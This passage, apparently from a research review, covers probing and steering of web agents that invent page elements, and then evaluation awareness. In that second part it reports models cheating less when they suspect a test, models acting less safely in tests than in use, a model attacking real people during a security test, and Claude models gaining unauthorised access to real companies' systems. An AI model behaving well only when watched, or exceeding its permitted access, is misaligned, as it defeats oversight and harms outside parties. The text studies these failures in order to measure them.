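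A linear probe could predict these errors before the model began its answer. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the error was already determined by that point. The probe may instead have detected that the page was difficult, for instance because it had no search box. Testing a predictor based only on the page and the task would help separate these explanations.

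Steering gave causal evidence. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction as the model began to name a page element corrected 85% of the errors but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. In a calculation for 1,000 actions with the same error rate, edits to individual parts of the network did far worse.

| Edit | Errors that remain | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 0 | 326 |
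| Best edit to attention heads and feed-forward layers | 297 | 16 | 313 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 49 | 47 | 96 |

An action counts as "corrected" if it appears on the list, even if it is the wrong choice for the task. The direction also depended on the list's format. When the researchers changed the list from JSON to numbered lines, the probe became much less accurate and steering had much less effect. A direction that represented "this element does not exist" should have worked in both formats.

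Tracing the cause through the network was also difficult. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold made the model produce invalid actions, but these were nonsense strings rather than the plausible search boxes it normally invented, so the edit had caused a different failure. Corrupting the list of actions often had no effect, because in half of the valid steps the model had already used the same element and could copy it from its history.

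Removing the model's chosen action from the list produced an invented element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs could no longer be compared after one step. Experimenters could avoid part of this problem by saving copies of websites and comparing single steps, as they do with simulated games, but they would still have to explain failures that build up over many steps. For now, they can use the internal analysis to predict and reduce this failure much better than they can use it to explain it.

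### Agents that recognise the experiment

Unlike the maze-solving network, language models are trained on text about experiments, including tests of AI systems, and they often detect that they are in one. Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but such monitoring may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute's pre-release tests of new models indicate that AI systems are losing some of the properties that make them possible to monitor.

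An agent's awareness of being tested can undermine a behavioural experiment in two ways. The results may hold only during tests, or the experimenter's change may itself make the agent more suspicious. Suppose a researcher tells an office agent in half of its runs that nobody is monitoring it, and the agent leaves confidential files alone in every run. Monitoring may make no difference to the agent, or the message may have looked like a trap, so that the agent behaved well because it suspected a test. Fixing the random seed would not separate these explanations, because the message can change both the agent's belief about monitoring and its suspicion that it is being tested.

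One way to measure the effect is to tell the agent it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. peralice calls the work very tentative.

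Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in a larger comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured greatly improved their behavior if the description was correct and greatly worsened it if the description was wrong.

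The two results may be compatible, since the models and tasks differed. The line that peralice added also mentioned agent behaviour, so it hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that there was a test. An experimenter therefore needs to know what the agent thinks the test is for, not only how often it mentions being tested.

Internal measurements can detect that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

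A model's own account of its situation isn't conclusive either. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

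Experimenters can be wrong about the situation too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

Editing activations doesn't by itself prevent a model's suspicion of being tested from affecting the results. If researchers record and patch activations only during tests, they learn how the model works when it may suspect a test. Editing the model's awareness of being tested is more useful, because the scenario can stay the same. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour rose.

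The same edit could check the invented experiment on monitoring. Let B be the rate at which the office agent opens confidential files. The researcher would measure the effect of the message with and without the edit, and calculate

(B_message − B_no message) with the edit − (B_message − B_no message) without it.

A large difference would suggest that awareness of testing had distorted the original result. A difference near zero would be reassuring only if the edit had removed the awareness, which is hard to guarantee. The grid-world experiment shows that information can remain elsewhere after an edit to one layer, and the web agent's probe shows that a direction found with one kind of prompt may fail with another. The researcher also needs to run a control using random vectors of the same size and check that the agent can still do ordinary work.

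Observing agents in real use avoids staged scenarios, but it doesn't let researchers choose the conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke failures.
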